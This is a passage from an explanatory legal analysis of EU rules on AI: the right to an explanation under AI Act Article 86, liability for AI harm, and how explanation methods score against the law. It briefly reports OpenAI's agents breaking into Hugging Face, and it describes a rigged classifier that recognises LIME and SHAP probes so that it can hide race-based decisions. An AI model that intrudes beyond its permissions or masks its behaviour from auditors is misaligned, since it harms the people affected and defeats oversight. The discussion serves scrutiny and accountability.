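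Article 86 sets no deadline and no rules on form or cost. Hospes and colleagues recommend borrowing these from the GDPR, so a company would answer free of charge, in plain language and within a month, or up to three months for complex requests. They also advise companies to reply even when the right does not apply, explaining why, and to name someone who can arrange a human review. The more serious the likely harm, the more detailed the explanation should be. These suggestions are sensible, but even a month is long for a job applicant, because the retailer may have filled all ten posts by then.

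Hospes and colleagues give an example that shows how hard it can be to choose when to inform people. A company uses emotion recognition to analyse calls to its hotline. Much later, it decides to cancel the contracts of customers whom the software had classed as "very dissatisfied". Hospes and colleagues propose that the company announce the use of AI at the start of the call, for example in a recorded message, and explain the right again when it cancels the contract. The second notice is more useful, since few callers will remember a recording they heard months earlier.

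BEUC, which had called for the right during the negotiations, wants official guidelines that go further. Its main demands are:

- deployers should explain significant decisions without waiting for a request
- a deployer that thinks it owes no explanation should give reasons for its refusal within a short, fixed period
- the explanation should enable people to recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight
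- people should be able to follow up an explanation with a complaint to the authorities

The demand that companies give reasons when they refuse a request is modest and would make it harder for them to ignore requests. Unprompted explanations would help people who don't know they have the right, but guidelines probably cannot require them, because Article 86 gives a right to "obtain" an explanation and creates no express duty to volunteer one. BEUC accepts that new legislation may be necessary if guidelines prove insufficient. Its demand on breaches is the most ambitious. The retailer could tell the applicant who supervised the tool, but it may not know whether the supplier trained it on biased data. A company that does know of a breach has a strong incentive not to disclose it.

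Hospes and colleagues describe the risk that explanations disclose trade secrets and weaken firms whose advantage depends on a secret algorithm. They also acknowledge that some machine-learning systems are technically difficult to explain, but reply that nobody is entitled to an account of every parameter, which could be incomprehensible anyway. In the retailer's case, one letter about a 14-month gap reveals little, although applicants who pooled their letters, as Uber drivers might, could work out the weights.

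Another concern is the time it takes to write explanations. If all 390 rejected applicants asked and each answer took 20 minutes, the retailer would spend 130 hours on them. Few are likely to ask, but under BEUC's proposal for unprompted explanations, the retailer would have to write to all of them. It could generate the part about the score automatically, but explaining the recruiter's reasons would take longer unless she had recorded them as she went along.

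### Whether anyone can use the right yet

Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, although the rules for high-risk systems have been postponed. The 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delayed those rules, which are in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it keeps the Act's general starting date. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date, but it predates the amendment. A briefing for companies, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also states that all provisions the amendment had not postponed began to apply on that date. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk marks no amendment to Article 86 but does not give a date for it.

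On this reading, the rejected applicant can already demand an explanation. The legislators rewrote the list of exceptions to the general date of application and could easily have added Article 86. Their main reasons for the delay, missing standards and unprepared authorities, also have little to do with explaining a rejection, since a recruiter can say why she preferred another candidate without a technical standard.

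The opposing argument is that the right depends on rules that do not apply yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk and exempts harmless ones, does not apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, the retailer could argue that its tool is not legally a high-risk system, even though Annex III mentions recruitment.

The amended Article 111 also strengthens this argument. It exempts unchanged systems already on the market, and the exemption applies to their "operators", as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes. Operators include deployers, and every recruitment tool now in use was on the market before December 2027. An applicant who relied on Article 86 today would therefore probably lose, although no court appears to have decided the question. She would do better to base her request on the GDPR.

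Read literally, Article 111 would also let the retailer keep using an unchanged tool for years after 2027 without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. A court might interpret it more narrowly, because the amendment's recital 39 says the grace period is meant to give providers time and refers to certification and design, neither of which a deployer needs in order to explain a rejection. But the article exempts operators from the whole Act except its prohibitions. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

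Two courts have nevertheless asked the CJEU about Article 86. In one case, a Bulgarian phone company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argued that the article covered the company's automatic calculation of fees (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making*, 2025). The first of the Bulgarian court's 17 questions is whether a consumer may learn which elements and parameters produced an automated invoice (EUR-Lex, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA*, 2025). Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, wrote in May that neither case could succeed on Article 86 yet and that both had other structural problems. One difficulty in the Bulgarian case is that Annex III does not list phone bills.

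The other case, C-245/25, raises a more useful question. As EU Law Radar quotes it, the court asks whether it is enough that an expert has verified an AI-generated result using professional skill and experience. It should not be enough, because even if the result is correct, the person still would not know what the system contributed or which elements decided her case.

### Complaints and fines

If the retailer refuses to explain, the applicant can complain to the national market surveillance authority under Article 85. In the summer of 2026, however, the Future of Privacy Forum found that only a few member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for the Act. Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had done so, while the contact points for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were still provisional.

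A breach of Article 86 does not automatically carry one of the fines the Act sets out. Article 99 lists the duties whose breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Hospes and colleagues point out that the list includes deployers' duties under Article 26 but not Article 86. A retailer that never tells applicants about its AI tool could therefore face this fine, while one that tells them but refuses every request for an explanation might not.

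Member states can close this gap, because Article 99 also requires them to set penalties for any infringement of the Act. These can be fines or non-monetary measures such as warnings, so the same refusal to give an explanation could lead to a fine in one country and only a warning in another.

The 2026 amendment creates an exception for systems under the AI Office's supervision. The AI Office may impose the fines in Article 99 for a breach of any applicable provision, including those not on the list. Its powers extend to deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group. If a large AI company built a recruitment tool on its own general-purpose model and used it to hire staff, the AI Office could fine that company for refusing to explain a rejection, but it could not fine a retailer that bought the same tool. This distinction makes sense as a way to divide work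 between authorities, but not from the applicant's point of view.

Consumer organisations may be able to enforce Article 86 on behalf of groups of consumers, because the AI Act is on the list of laws covered by the EU's Representative Actions Directive. Hospes and colleagues report that commentators consider Article 86 particularly suitable for such actions. For example, a consumer group could sue an insurer that sends every customer the same uninformative explanation of a higher health insurance premium. The directive would probably not cover job applicants, because it protects consumers.

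## The withdrawn AI Liability Directive: who answers for harm

A person harmed by an AI system usually has to sue under national law for compensation, because neither an explanation under Article 86 nor a fine for refusing one provides it. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. A new directive on defective products will help people who suffer injuries or damage to their property. Those who lose money or a job opportunity will still depend mostly on national law.

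### Why fault is hard to prove

Suppose the hospital in the earlier example relies on the tool's estimate of a 4 per cent risk of death and sends the pneumonia patient with asthma home. Two days later she is in intensive care. She survives with permanent lung damage and loses €38,000 in earnings.

To win a negligence claim against the software company, she must show that it was careless, for example by training the tool on old records without checking how hospitals had treated asthma patients. She must also show that this carelessness caused the low estimate, that the estimate led to her discharge, and that the discharge damaged her lungs. Her medical file may help her prove the discharge and the injury, but the evidence about the tool is in the company's technical documentation, which she has no right to see.

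The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) states in its recitals that an injured person may find it "excessively difficult, if not impossible" to prove her case because some AI systems are opaque, complex and autonomous. The Commission also expected high upfront costs to deter people from suing.

### Disclosure and the presumption of causation

The proposal would have given her two tools. The first was disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If she asked the company for its records and it refused, a court could order disclosure even before she sued, as long as she had enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court would limit the order to what was necessary and protect trade secrets, so she might receive the records on asthma patients but not the whole training set. If the company defied the order once she had sued, the court would presume the breach of duty she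 was trying to prove.

The other measure was a rebuttable presumption of causation. If the claimant proved that the company had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, and that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the tool's output, the court would presume that the breach had influenced the output unless the company proved otherwise. She would still have to prove that the output led to her injury.

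For providers of high-risk systems, the breach had to concern one of five listed matters, including the quality of the training data and the AI Act's requirements on transparency and human oversight. The inclusion of transparency would probably have helped few claimants, even though it seemed to increase the legal risk of selling an opaque tool. The breach also had to have influenced the system's output, and a vague manual would rarely have met that condition because it affects how a doctor interprets an estimate rather than the estimate itself.

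Recital 15 is a bigger obstacle for this patient. It excludes damage that follows from a human's assessment when the AI system only gave advice, because the damage can then be traced to a human act. A doctor decided to discharge her, so the proposal might not have helped her at all. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) criticises this exclusion because people may follow a system's advice without examining it properly. It suggests that courts could have avoided the problem by applying the reasoning of the SCHUFA ruling, which turns on how strongly the decision-maker relied on the score.

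### Why the Commission withdrew it

The Commission announced the withdrawal in its work programme of February 2025, citing "no foreseeable agreement". US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised the EU's approach to AI at a summit in Paris. According to Verfassungsblog, this may have influenced the decision, but the proposal's prospects were already poor. In May, Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October.

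Opponents mainly argued that other rules were enough. In *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg and AI Liability*, the law firm Reed Smith considers ordinary civil liability and the new product rules sufficient. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, also worried about overlap with the product rules but saw enough loopholes in them to continue with it.

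The objection that the directive was premature had some merit, because the AI Act duties whose breach would count as fault had not begun to apply. However, member states would have had two years to transpose the directive, so if legislators had adopted it in 2026, its rules would have taken effect at about the same time as those duties.

Supporters had promised benefits for companies too. The Commission estimated that more uniform rules would add €500 million to €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. That estimate looks optimistic because the proposal left the definitions of fault and damage to each member state. Companies would still have needed lawyers who knew each country's law, which is why Verfassungsblog concludes that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses.

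### How the new product rules treat software

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the new Product Liability Directive, replaces a directive from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product. The claimant must prove damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between them, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

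Several rules make this easier to prove:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court can also require it to present the evidence in an "easily understandable manner".
- If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective. It does the same if she shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage.
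- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes the causal link.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume it.

The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. The patient's claim would look like this under the two regimes:

| | Withdrawn proposal | Product Liability Directive |
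|---|---|---|
| Whom she can sue | The company or the hospital | The company, but not the hospital as user |
| Fault | She must prove it, unless the defendant defies a disclosure order | Irrelevant |
| Court-ordered disclosure | Possible before she sues | Once she has sued, unless national law allows it earlier |
| What the court may presume | That the fault influenced the estimate | A defect, its link to the injury, or both |
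| The doctor's part in the decision | Might exclude the claim | Does not reduce the company's liability |
| Compensation | Whatever national law allows | Her injury and the resulting €38,000 loss |

Suppose she sues the company, offering as evidence her discharge letter and a lung specialist's statement that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. That should make the claim plausible, so the company would have to disclose how its tool scores patients with asthma. The company might reply that nobody could have discovered the defect, which is a defence under the directive. But Caruana and colleagues described this error in 2015. The company would have a better defence if it could show that the hospital would have sent her home anyway.

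She has a good chance if the hospital bought a tool that came onto the market after 8 December. The 1985 directive still applies to older products, and it has no comparable rules on disclosure or presumptions.

The rule on technical complexity makes opacity a legal risk for manufacturers. The maker of a readable tool can rebut a mistaken claim by showing the court how the tool handles asthma. The maker of an equally safe black box may be unable to do this, and could have to pay for a defect that does not exist.

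If both tools are equally defective, the maker of the black box may have the advantage. The patient can see the error in the first tool's graph, but with the black box she has to persuade the court that a defect is likely from a single case. The directive therefore gives makers of safe tools a good reason to make them explainable, but a company that suspects a fault in its tool may still prefer not to investigate. The disclosure rule covers only evidence the company already has, so it may not help the patient if the company never tested the tool on people with asthma.

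### Harms outside the product rules

The Product Liability Directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data, unless the data is used for any professional purpose. Financial loss counts only if it results from such damage. The patient can therefore recover her lost earnings, but the directive gives nothing to a borrower who loses a house purchase because of a faulty credit score, or to a customer whose AI agent makes a bad payment. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell agents under their own brand, and notes that the bank JPMorgan leaves the customer to bear losses caused by its agent.

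The product rules also do not cover discrimination unless it causes a listed type of damage. The withdrawn proposal would have left the types of damage to national law, so it could have helped people claim compensation for discrimination where national law provides for it. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) used AI recruitment as an example.

In the earlier recruitment case, the 360 applicants whose CVs nobody read would have had the best chance of a claim under the proposal. The applicant in 31st place might have had none, because a recruiter assessed her CV before rejecting her. If so, neither of the two regimes would have covered her harm, even if the proposal had become law. She can still rely on EU equality law, under which an employer must disprove discrimination once the claimant presents facts that suggest it, and on the GDPR, which provides for compensation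 if a company breaches data protection rules. But neither gives her a right to ask a court for evidence about the AI system before she sues, as the proposal would have.

The argument over AI liability returned in October 2026, a few months after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Commission defended withdrawing the directive (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Kokalari's reply is weak on compensation, because the Commission wrote in 2022 that the AI Act's requirements give no individual relief to people who have suffered damage.

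Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants liability to cover testing and development as well, which would close a gap in the Product Liability Directive. Under the directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Only natural persons can claim for their own damage, so a company hacked by an experimental agent has to rely on national law.

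### Who has to prevent the harm

Political scientists use the term "forward-looking responsibility" for a duty to bring about a good result or prevent a bad one, as distinct from blame for something that has already happened. *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation* (2022), a study from Lund University, examined how EU documents up to the 2021 proposal for the AI Act assigned such duties. It discusses three grounds for giving someone a duty: contributing to the problem, benefiting from the activity, or being in a position to act.

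In its 2020 White Paper, the Commission proposed assigning duties mainly by who was "best placed" to address each risk, for example the developer during development. This is sensible, since a hospital using an AI system cannot choose its training data. But the study points out that responsibility also brings influence. A company that has to build ethical values into its system also gets a say in what those values are, and the largest companies already have a lot of influence.

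The AI Act largely follows this approach in dividing duties between providers and deployers. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. The same article requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs.

Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment before a system's first use. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may affect, what could go wrong, who will oversee it and what they will do if harm occurs. They must then report the results to the market surveillance authority. The bank's lending system and the retailer's recruitment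 tool are both in Annex III, but only the bank would have to make this assessment. For Annex III systems, the duty starts in December 2027.

A good assessment could show the bank that its address rule penalises seasonal workers. The bank could then check whether they default more often and, if they don't, drop the rule before refusing anyone credit. It can do this with its own customer data. If it buys a score from an agency instead, it must rely on what the agency tells it about the model, and Article 27 refers it to the provider's instructions for use.

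The duty to train staff has become weaker. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to do what they could to ensure a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Since the 2026 amendment, they only have to support the development of AI literacy and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. A hospital could probably comply with a short course, even if some doctors still misread the risk score. The change matters more for the many systems that are not high-risk, because Article 26 requires those who oversee high-risk systems to be competent.

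This softening fits the pattern described in *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation*, which found that competition was the primary value in the EU's policy process. The policy documents repeatedly called for safety and ethics, but only if these did not hold back innovation. The study predates both the amendment and the withdrawal of the liability proposal, so it cannot explain either. However, the Commission presented both as part of its effort to simplify the law and make Europe more competitive.

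### What model makers owe to those who build on them

Many AI systems run on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, made by another company. Under Article 53, the maker must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties. Annex XII lists the minimum, including the model's architecture, its permitted uses and the type and origin of its training data. The maker may still protect its trade secrets. It owes this information to companies that integrate the model into their own AI systems, so a retailer that buys a finished recruitment tool has no claim to it.

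These duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. About three weeks later, the Commission began asking model makers about their safety practices, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

Makers of the most powerful models can also sign a code of practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign responsibility within the company for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. This should make it harder for a company to claim that no one was responsible for a risk, but it does not help a software company find out why the model gave one applicant a low score.

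### When the deployer cannot reconstruct the decision

Piernot and the lawyer Ana Jankov argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies commonly log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, the instructions given to the model, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds applied afterwards.

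Suppose the retailer's recruitment tool runs on a language model. It gives an applicant 74 points in January, and the tool's supplier switches to a newer version of the model in February. In March, the applicant asks why she got 74. When the retailer enters her CV again, she gets 83. The retailer's log contains the CV and the 74 points, but nothing that would explain the difference.

| Party | What it is likely to hold | What it may lack |
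|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Training records and old model versions | The CV, the job and the recruiter's decision |
| Tool supplier | Instructions to the model, scoring rules and update dates | The model's training data and the recruiter's reasons |
| Retailer | The CV, the score and the recruiter's notes | The model version and how it produced the score |

The retailer could tell her how the recruiter used the score, but any reason it gave for the 74 points would be a guess. A SHAP chart made in March would explain the 83 points instead. The retailer could have avoided this with a contract that required the supplier to record the version and settings behind every score and keep old versions available for testing. A large retailer can probably insist on such a clause, but a bakery hiring two assistants will have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

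The pneumonia patient has more choice than the job applicant about whom to pursue. Under the Product Liability Directive, the company that made the tool is also liable for defective components it has built in, and if several companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. They can settle their shares afterwards. Under Article 86, the job applicant can demand an explanation only from the deployer, even if the supplier has the records.

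## Tests of explanation methods against what the law asks

A company that owes someone an explanation must choose how to produce it, because neither the GDPR nor the AI Act prescribes a method. In April 2026, Sovrano and colleagues scored ten explanation methods against the AI Act, and SHAP came first under every provision they examined. But a high score is of limited use to a refused borrower, because explanation methods often contradict one another and the company that runs them can steer the result. Even an accurate account of a model does not show that its decision was right.

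### How the compliance scores work

Sovrano and colleagues collected 30 surveys that together cover more than 100 methods, and concentrated on methods that at least ten of the surveys cite. They rated each one from 1 ("not exhibited") to 5 ("fully exhibited") on seven properties in three groups:

- Faithfulness: the explanation names only inputs that influenced the output (no false positives), leaves out only inputs that did not (no false negatives), and covers the model's full rationale (completeness).
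- Robustness: similar cases get similar explanations (stability), and specially crafted inputs cannot easily distort them (adversarial robustness).
- Complexity: the explanation uses few factors (sparsity), or goes into detail (level of detail).

A legal expert on the team then identified which properties each provision requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. For Article 86, the right to an explanation, the team treats stability, sparsity and the absence of false positives and false negatives as mandatory, and adversarial robustness as partly required. Completeness and level of detail do not count for Article 86 but are mandatory for the technical documentation, where sparsity does not count.

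A method must also provide the kind of explanation that the particular provision requires. Partial dependence plots show how a model's average output changes with one input, so they score zero for Article 86, which concerns individual decisions. LIME scores zero for the technical documentation because it can only explain individual cases.

For any other method *a* and provision *r*, the score is

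$$S(a,r)=\frac{1}{|R_r|}\sum_{p\in R_r}\frac{\sum_{s\in p}\lambda_s\,q(a,s)}{\sum_{s\in p}\lambda_s}$$

Here *R<sub>r</sub>* is the set of groups that matter for the provision, λ<sub>s</sub> is the legal weight of property *s*, and *q(a,s)* is the method's rating divided by 5. The formula takes a weighted average within each group and then an unweighted average of the group results.

Take Anchors, a later method by LIME's developers, which searches for a short if-then rule that nearly always leads to the same decision in similar cases. It has a 4 for false positives and a 3 for false negatives, so its faithfulness is (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.70. It has a 1 for stability and a 3 for adversarial robustness, which counts half, so its robustness is (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.33. It has a 5 for sparsity, which gives 1.00. The average of the three is 0.68. The same arithmetic gives these results for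 Article 86:

| Method | What it produces | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A share of the output for each input | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | A short if-then rule | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | Rules chosen with the help of SHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM | Facts whose presence or absence is decisive | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
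| DiCE | Several different counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| ICE | Curves of one person's output for each input | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| RuleFit | A weighted set of rules | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Decision tree | Yes-or-no questions that imitate the model | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| LIME | A simple weighted sum around one case | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

### Weaknesses of the scores

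Under the formula, a high rating on one mandatory property can offset failure on another. Anchors has the lowest possible rating for stability but comes second because its rules are short. A court would not accept an explanation that changes from one run to the next just because it is short. If each method's score were its lowest rating on any mandatory property, SHAP and RuleSHAP would tie for first place at 0.6, and Anchors would fall to 0.2. Even this scoring is generous, because dividing ratings by 5 gives a method 0.2 for a property it lacks entirely.

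In the worked example of the bank, the applicant has an insufficient income and a recent address, and under the bank's formula either is enough for a refusal. Anchors could therefore return "insufficient income, so refused" on one run and "recent address, so refused" on the next. Both rules hold without exception, but if she received only the first, she might raise her income, apply again and get another refusal.

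Completeness is meant to prevent this kind of omission, but the team does not require it for Article 86. That reading is defensible because the article requires only the "main elements" of the decision to be explained. Making completeness mandatory would lower SHAP's score to 0.76 and leave Anchors, RuleSHAP and CEM tied at 0.67. The scores would change little, but the bank would have to tell the applicant about both obstacles.

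The ratings are the least certain part of the comparison. Sovrano and colleagues had ChatGPT draft them, then reviewed the drafts against the research literature and changed every one, though the drafts could still have influenced the final ratings. Nobody outside the team rated the methods independently. The rankings held when the team shifted the legal weights up or down by as much as 0.2, but they are more sensitive to changes in the ratings. If Anchors had a 2 instead of a 3 for false negatives, it would drop from second place to fifth. SHAP's two 5s for faithfulness apply to exact values, but most software estimates those values. With 3s instead, SHAP would score 0.67 and fall just behind Anchors.

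The team did not check the scores with people affected by decisions, and it proposes that legal and technical experts assess them in real cases next. Studies in this field often lack checks with the people concerned. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, a 2026 paper, cites a review in which 97 per cent of the publications said that explanations serve users, but most had not tested this with any. Another review covered 381 papers, of which only 5 per cent focused on evaluating the methods in depth.

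Sovrano and colleagues state that their scores are not proof of compliance. The scores can help narrow the choice of explanation method. For example, a bank could use them to see that it shouldn't rely on LIME alone. But a company could wrongly present a score of "0.80" as evidence that its letters are lawful. Górski already complains that the language of explainable AI is often the only argument offered for legal compliance.

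A company may also need different methods for different laws. In *How should AI decisions be explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) looked beyond the AI Act to data protection, product safety and liability, and the duties of company directors, who must check whether advice they rely on is plausible. They concluded that each area of law calls for explanations with different properties. For example, a director needs to know whether to trust a recommendation, while a court in a liability case needs to know what went wrong. Fresz and colleagues also found that most current methods do not guarantee a correct explanation. SHAP could still get top marks because the ratings only compare the ten methods with one another.

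### Methods that disagree and companies that choose

How a bank applies an explanation method can matter as much as which method it chooses. In the worked example, SHAP gave the refused applicant's address either −20 points or 0, depending on which reference customer the bank compared her with. A bank that does not want to disclose its address rule could choose the comparison that gives 0, and the numbers it reported would still be correct. The applicant could notice the problem only if she knew that the bank would have refused the reference customer too.

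*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains why such numbers are easy to misread. Most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference group. They show what would happen if someone changed one fact only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that rarely hold. Suppose another applicant has lived at her address for years but earns too little, so she scores 50. An attribution shows that her income lowered her score. She takes a better-paid job in another city, applies again and still scores 50, because the move has reset her time at her address.

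Explanations also vary between models that make the same decisions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models of different types, such as weighted sums and decision trees, whose predictions agree. Their attributions still differ because each type of model represents an input's contribution differently, not because of chance differences in training. In a simple case, nearly all of a bank's customers who have lived at the same address for years might also have held the same job for years. One model could then rely on the address and another on the job, and they would reject almost the same customers for different reasons.

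This does not make the explanation of the bank's own model wrong, because under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment the bank has to explain the procedure it actually applied. But it weakens the bank's position if the applicant objects to the address rule, because the bank cannot easily say that it needs the rule if a model that ignores addresses is equally accurate.

It is more serious when two methods disagree about the same model, because the company can then pick the more convenient answer. Mainly for this reason, Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that explanation methods applied after the fact are unsuitable for meeting legal duties. They called a situation adversarial when the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests, as a lender and a refused borrower do. In a realistic case, they argued, many explanations are technically defensible and there is no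 agreed way to single out the right one. The lender can therefore choose the explanation that serves it best, and the borrower cannot prove that the choice was wrong.

A company could go further than picking a convenient setting and rig its model so that the explanations mislead, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated in 2020. LIME and the usual version of SHAP test a model on altered cases that often look unlike any real person. The researchers built a classifier that detected these artificial cases and gave harmless answers to them, but classified real people by race alone. The explanations therefore mostly pointed to irrelevant factors. The trick worked better against LIME than against SHAP. The adversarial robustness rating in the compliance scores offers limited reassurance here, because it covers manipulation through specially crafted inputs, not an operator who rigs the model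 or picks a convenient setting.

Few banks are likely to build such a trap, since anyone who found it would have clear evidence of intent. Choosing a flattering reference group is easier, and the bank can defend it as a technical decision.

Bordt and colleagues' conclusion is too broad. Courts often rely on evidence from a party with an interest in the outcome, but they let the other side examine it. Some explanations are also easy to check. If the bank tells the applicant that she would have received the loan with a sufficient income and a long-held address, anyone with access to the model can enter those facts and see the result. A single run of the model could not refute an attribution such as "income: −20". The argument is strongest when only the lender has access to the model and the borrower has to take its word, which is still the usual situation.

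### Whether the decision was right

Even an honest and faithful explanation may not help someone overturn a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that counterfactuals have become the standard machine learning method for helping people understand decisions and get a different one in future. That helps an applicant who accepts a bank's refusal, but one who thinks the bank misjudged her needs evidence of an error.

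Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, worked out what explanation methods can contribute to that. They use the bank's own aim as the standard. Let *x* be the true facts about the applicant, *p(x)* the real probability that someone with those facts repays, and τ the minimum probability the bank accepts. The bank should approve her if

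$$p(x)>\tau$$

The bank knows neither *p* nor, for certain, *x*. It has a model's estimate *p̂* and its own records *x̃*, so it approves her if

$$\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau$$

Suppose τ is 90 per cent. If people like her repay 93 per cent of the time but the model estimates 86 per cent, the refusal is an error by the bank's own standard. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a decision epistemically contestable. If the true figure is 86 per cent and she would have repaid, the bank has judged the known facts correctly but still misjudged her. They call this normatively contestable, and it is the stronger ground for overturning the decision.

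An explanation method can expose an error only if the person using it has some idea of how a good model should behave. For instance, a loan applicant may think that nearly identical applicants should get the same result. A counterfactual shows her that she would have received the loan if she had lived at her address for one more month. If she is right that a month should make no difference, one of the two decisions is wrong. But the mistake may be the approval in the hypothetical case, in which case the bank was right to refuse her.

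Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this limit applies to all three methods they examine. At best, Counterfactuals and Anchors can reveal that the model makes a wrong decision somewhere near the applicant's case. LIME reveals even less. If it shows that asking for a larger loan improves her chances, which seems absurd, the model's estimates must be wrong somewhere near her case, but possibly not by enough to change any decision. Almost every model has errors of this kind. The proofs also assume that the person's expectation is correct. But someone may expect a one-year age difference not to matter, for example, when a lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently.

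They propose three other kinds of evidence. One is evidence that the data is wrong. If the bank recorded the wrong moving date and the correct one would reverse the result, the bank has to concede or dispute its own model. To check this, the applicant needs to see her data and try a limited number of alternative inputs. A second kind is evidence the model never considered, such as proof that her car loan ends in four weeks.

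The most unusual proposal is for the bank to report, along with its decision, the minimum chance that an equally good model chosen at random would be wrong about the applicant. Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, including the random numbers that start the process, so the bank could have ended up with a different model that was just as good. Suppose it trains 100 equally good models in the same way, and 35 would approve the applicant while 65 would refuse her. If she deserves the loan, 65 models are wrong about her, and if she does not, 35 are. A model chosen at random therefore has at least a 35 per cent chance of being wrong about her.

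The figure is a good reason to have a person review the case but a weak reason to reverse the refusal, because most of the models produce the same result. It would also be expensive for a small lender to calculate. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge the costs but argue that the right to contest may be meaningless without such evidence, and that a company unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

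They say the GDPR arguably gives people access to all three kinds of evidence already, and that a standard technical explanation alone does not satisfy it. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment partly supports them, because the CJEU suggested telling a person how different data would have changed the result, which is close to letting her try other inputs. But the CJEU did not say she was entitled to the outputs of 99 models the bank never used, and these are hard to fit under a duty to explain the procedure it did use.

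The theorems also cover only mistakes about facts and probabilities. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out ethical objections, such as discrimination, where a faithful explanation can be enough to start a dispute. The job applicant who learns that a gap for maternity leave lowered her score by 14 points can object without first proving that she was among the best candidates.

### Interpretable models, audits and benchmarks

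One response to these problems is to use a model that needs no separate explanation method. Rudin recommends this for high-stakes decisions, and Fresz and colleagues list it among the possible solutions. The bank's short scoring formula, for example, needs no explanation method that could be manipulated or contradicted by another. A company can still mislead people by quoting the formula selectively, and an interpretable model can be as wrong about an applicant as any other. But once the applicant or an expert sees the formula, they can dispute the rule itself without first having to establish what it is.

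Fresz and colleagues also suggest combining several explanation methods. Disagreement between the methods would be a useful warning, but agreement is less informative because methods that test a model on similar artificial cases can miss the same problems.

If a company keeps using a black-box model, an outside auditor can check its explanations. The company could fix its explanation method, reference group and settings before it makes any decisions, so that it cannot choose them to suit a particular complaint. The auditor could then regenerate the explanations for 200 past refusals and compare them with the letters sent to applicants. In case the model treats artificial cases differently from real ones, the auditor should also submit real applicants' records through the normal application system. If two real applicants differed in little except ethnic origin and only one received a loan,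 a harmless explanation would not be enough to rule out discrimination.

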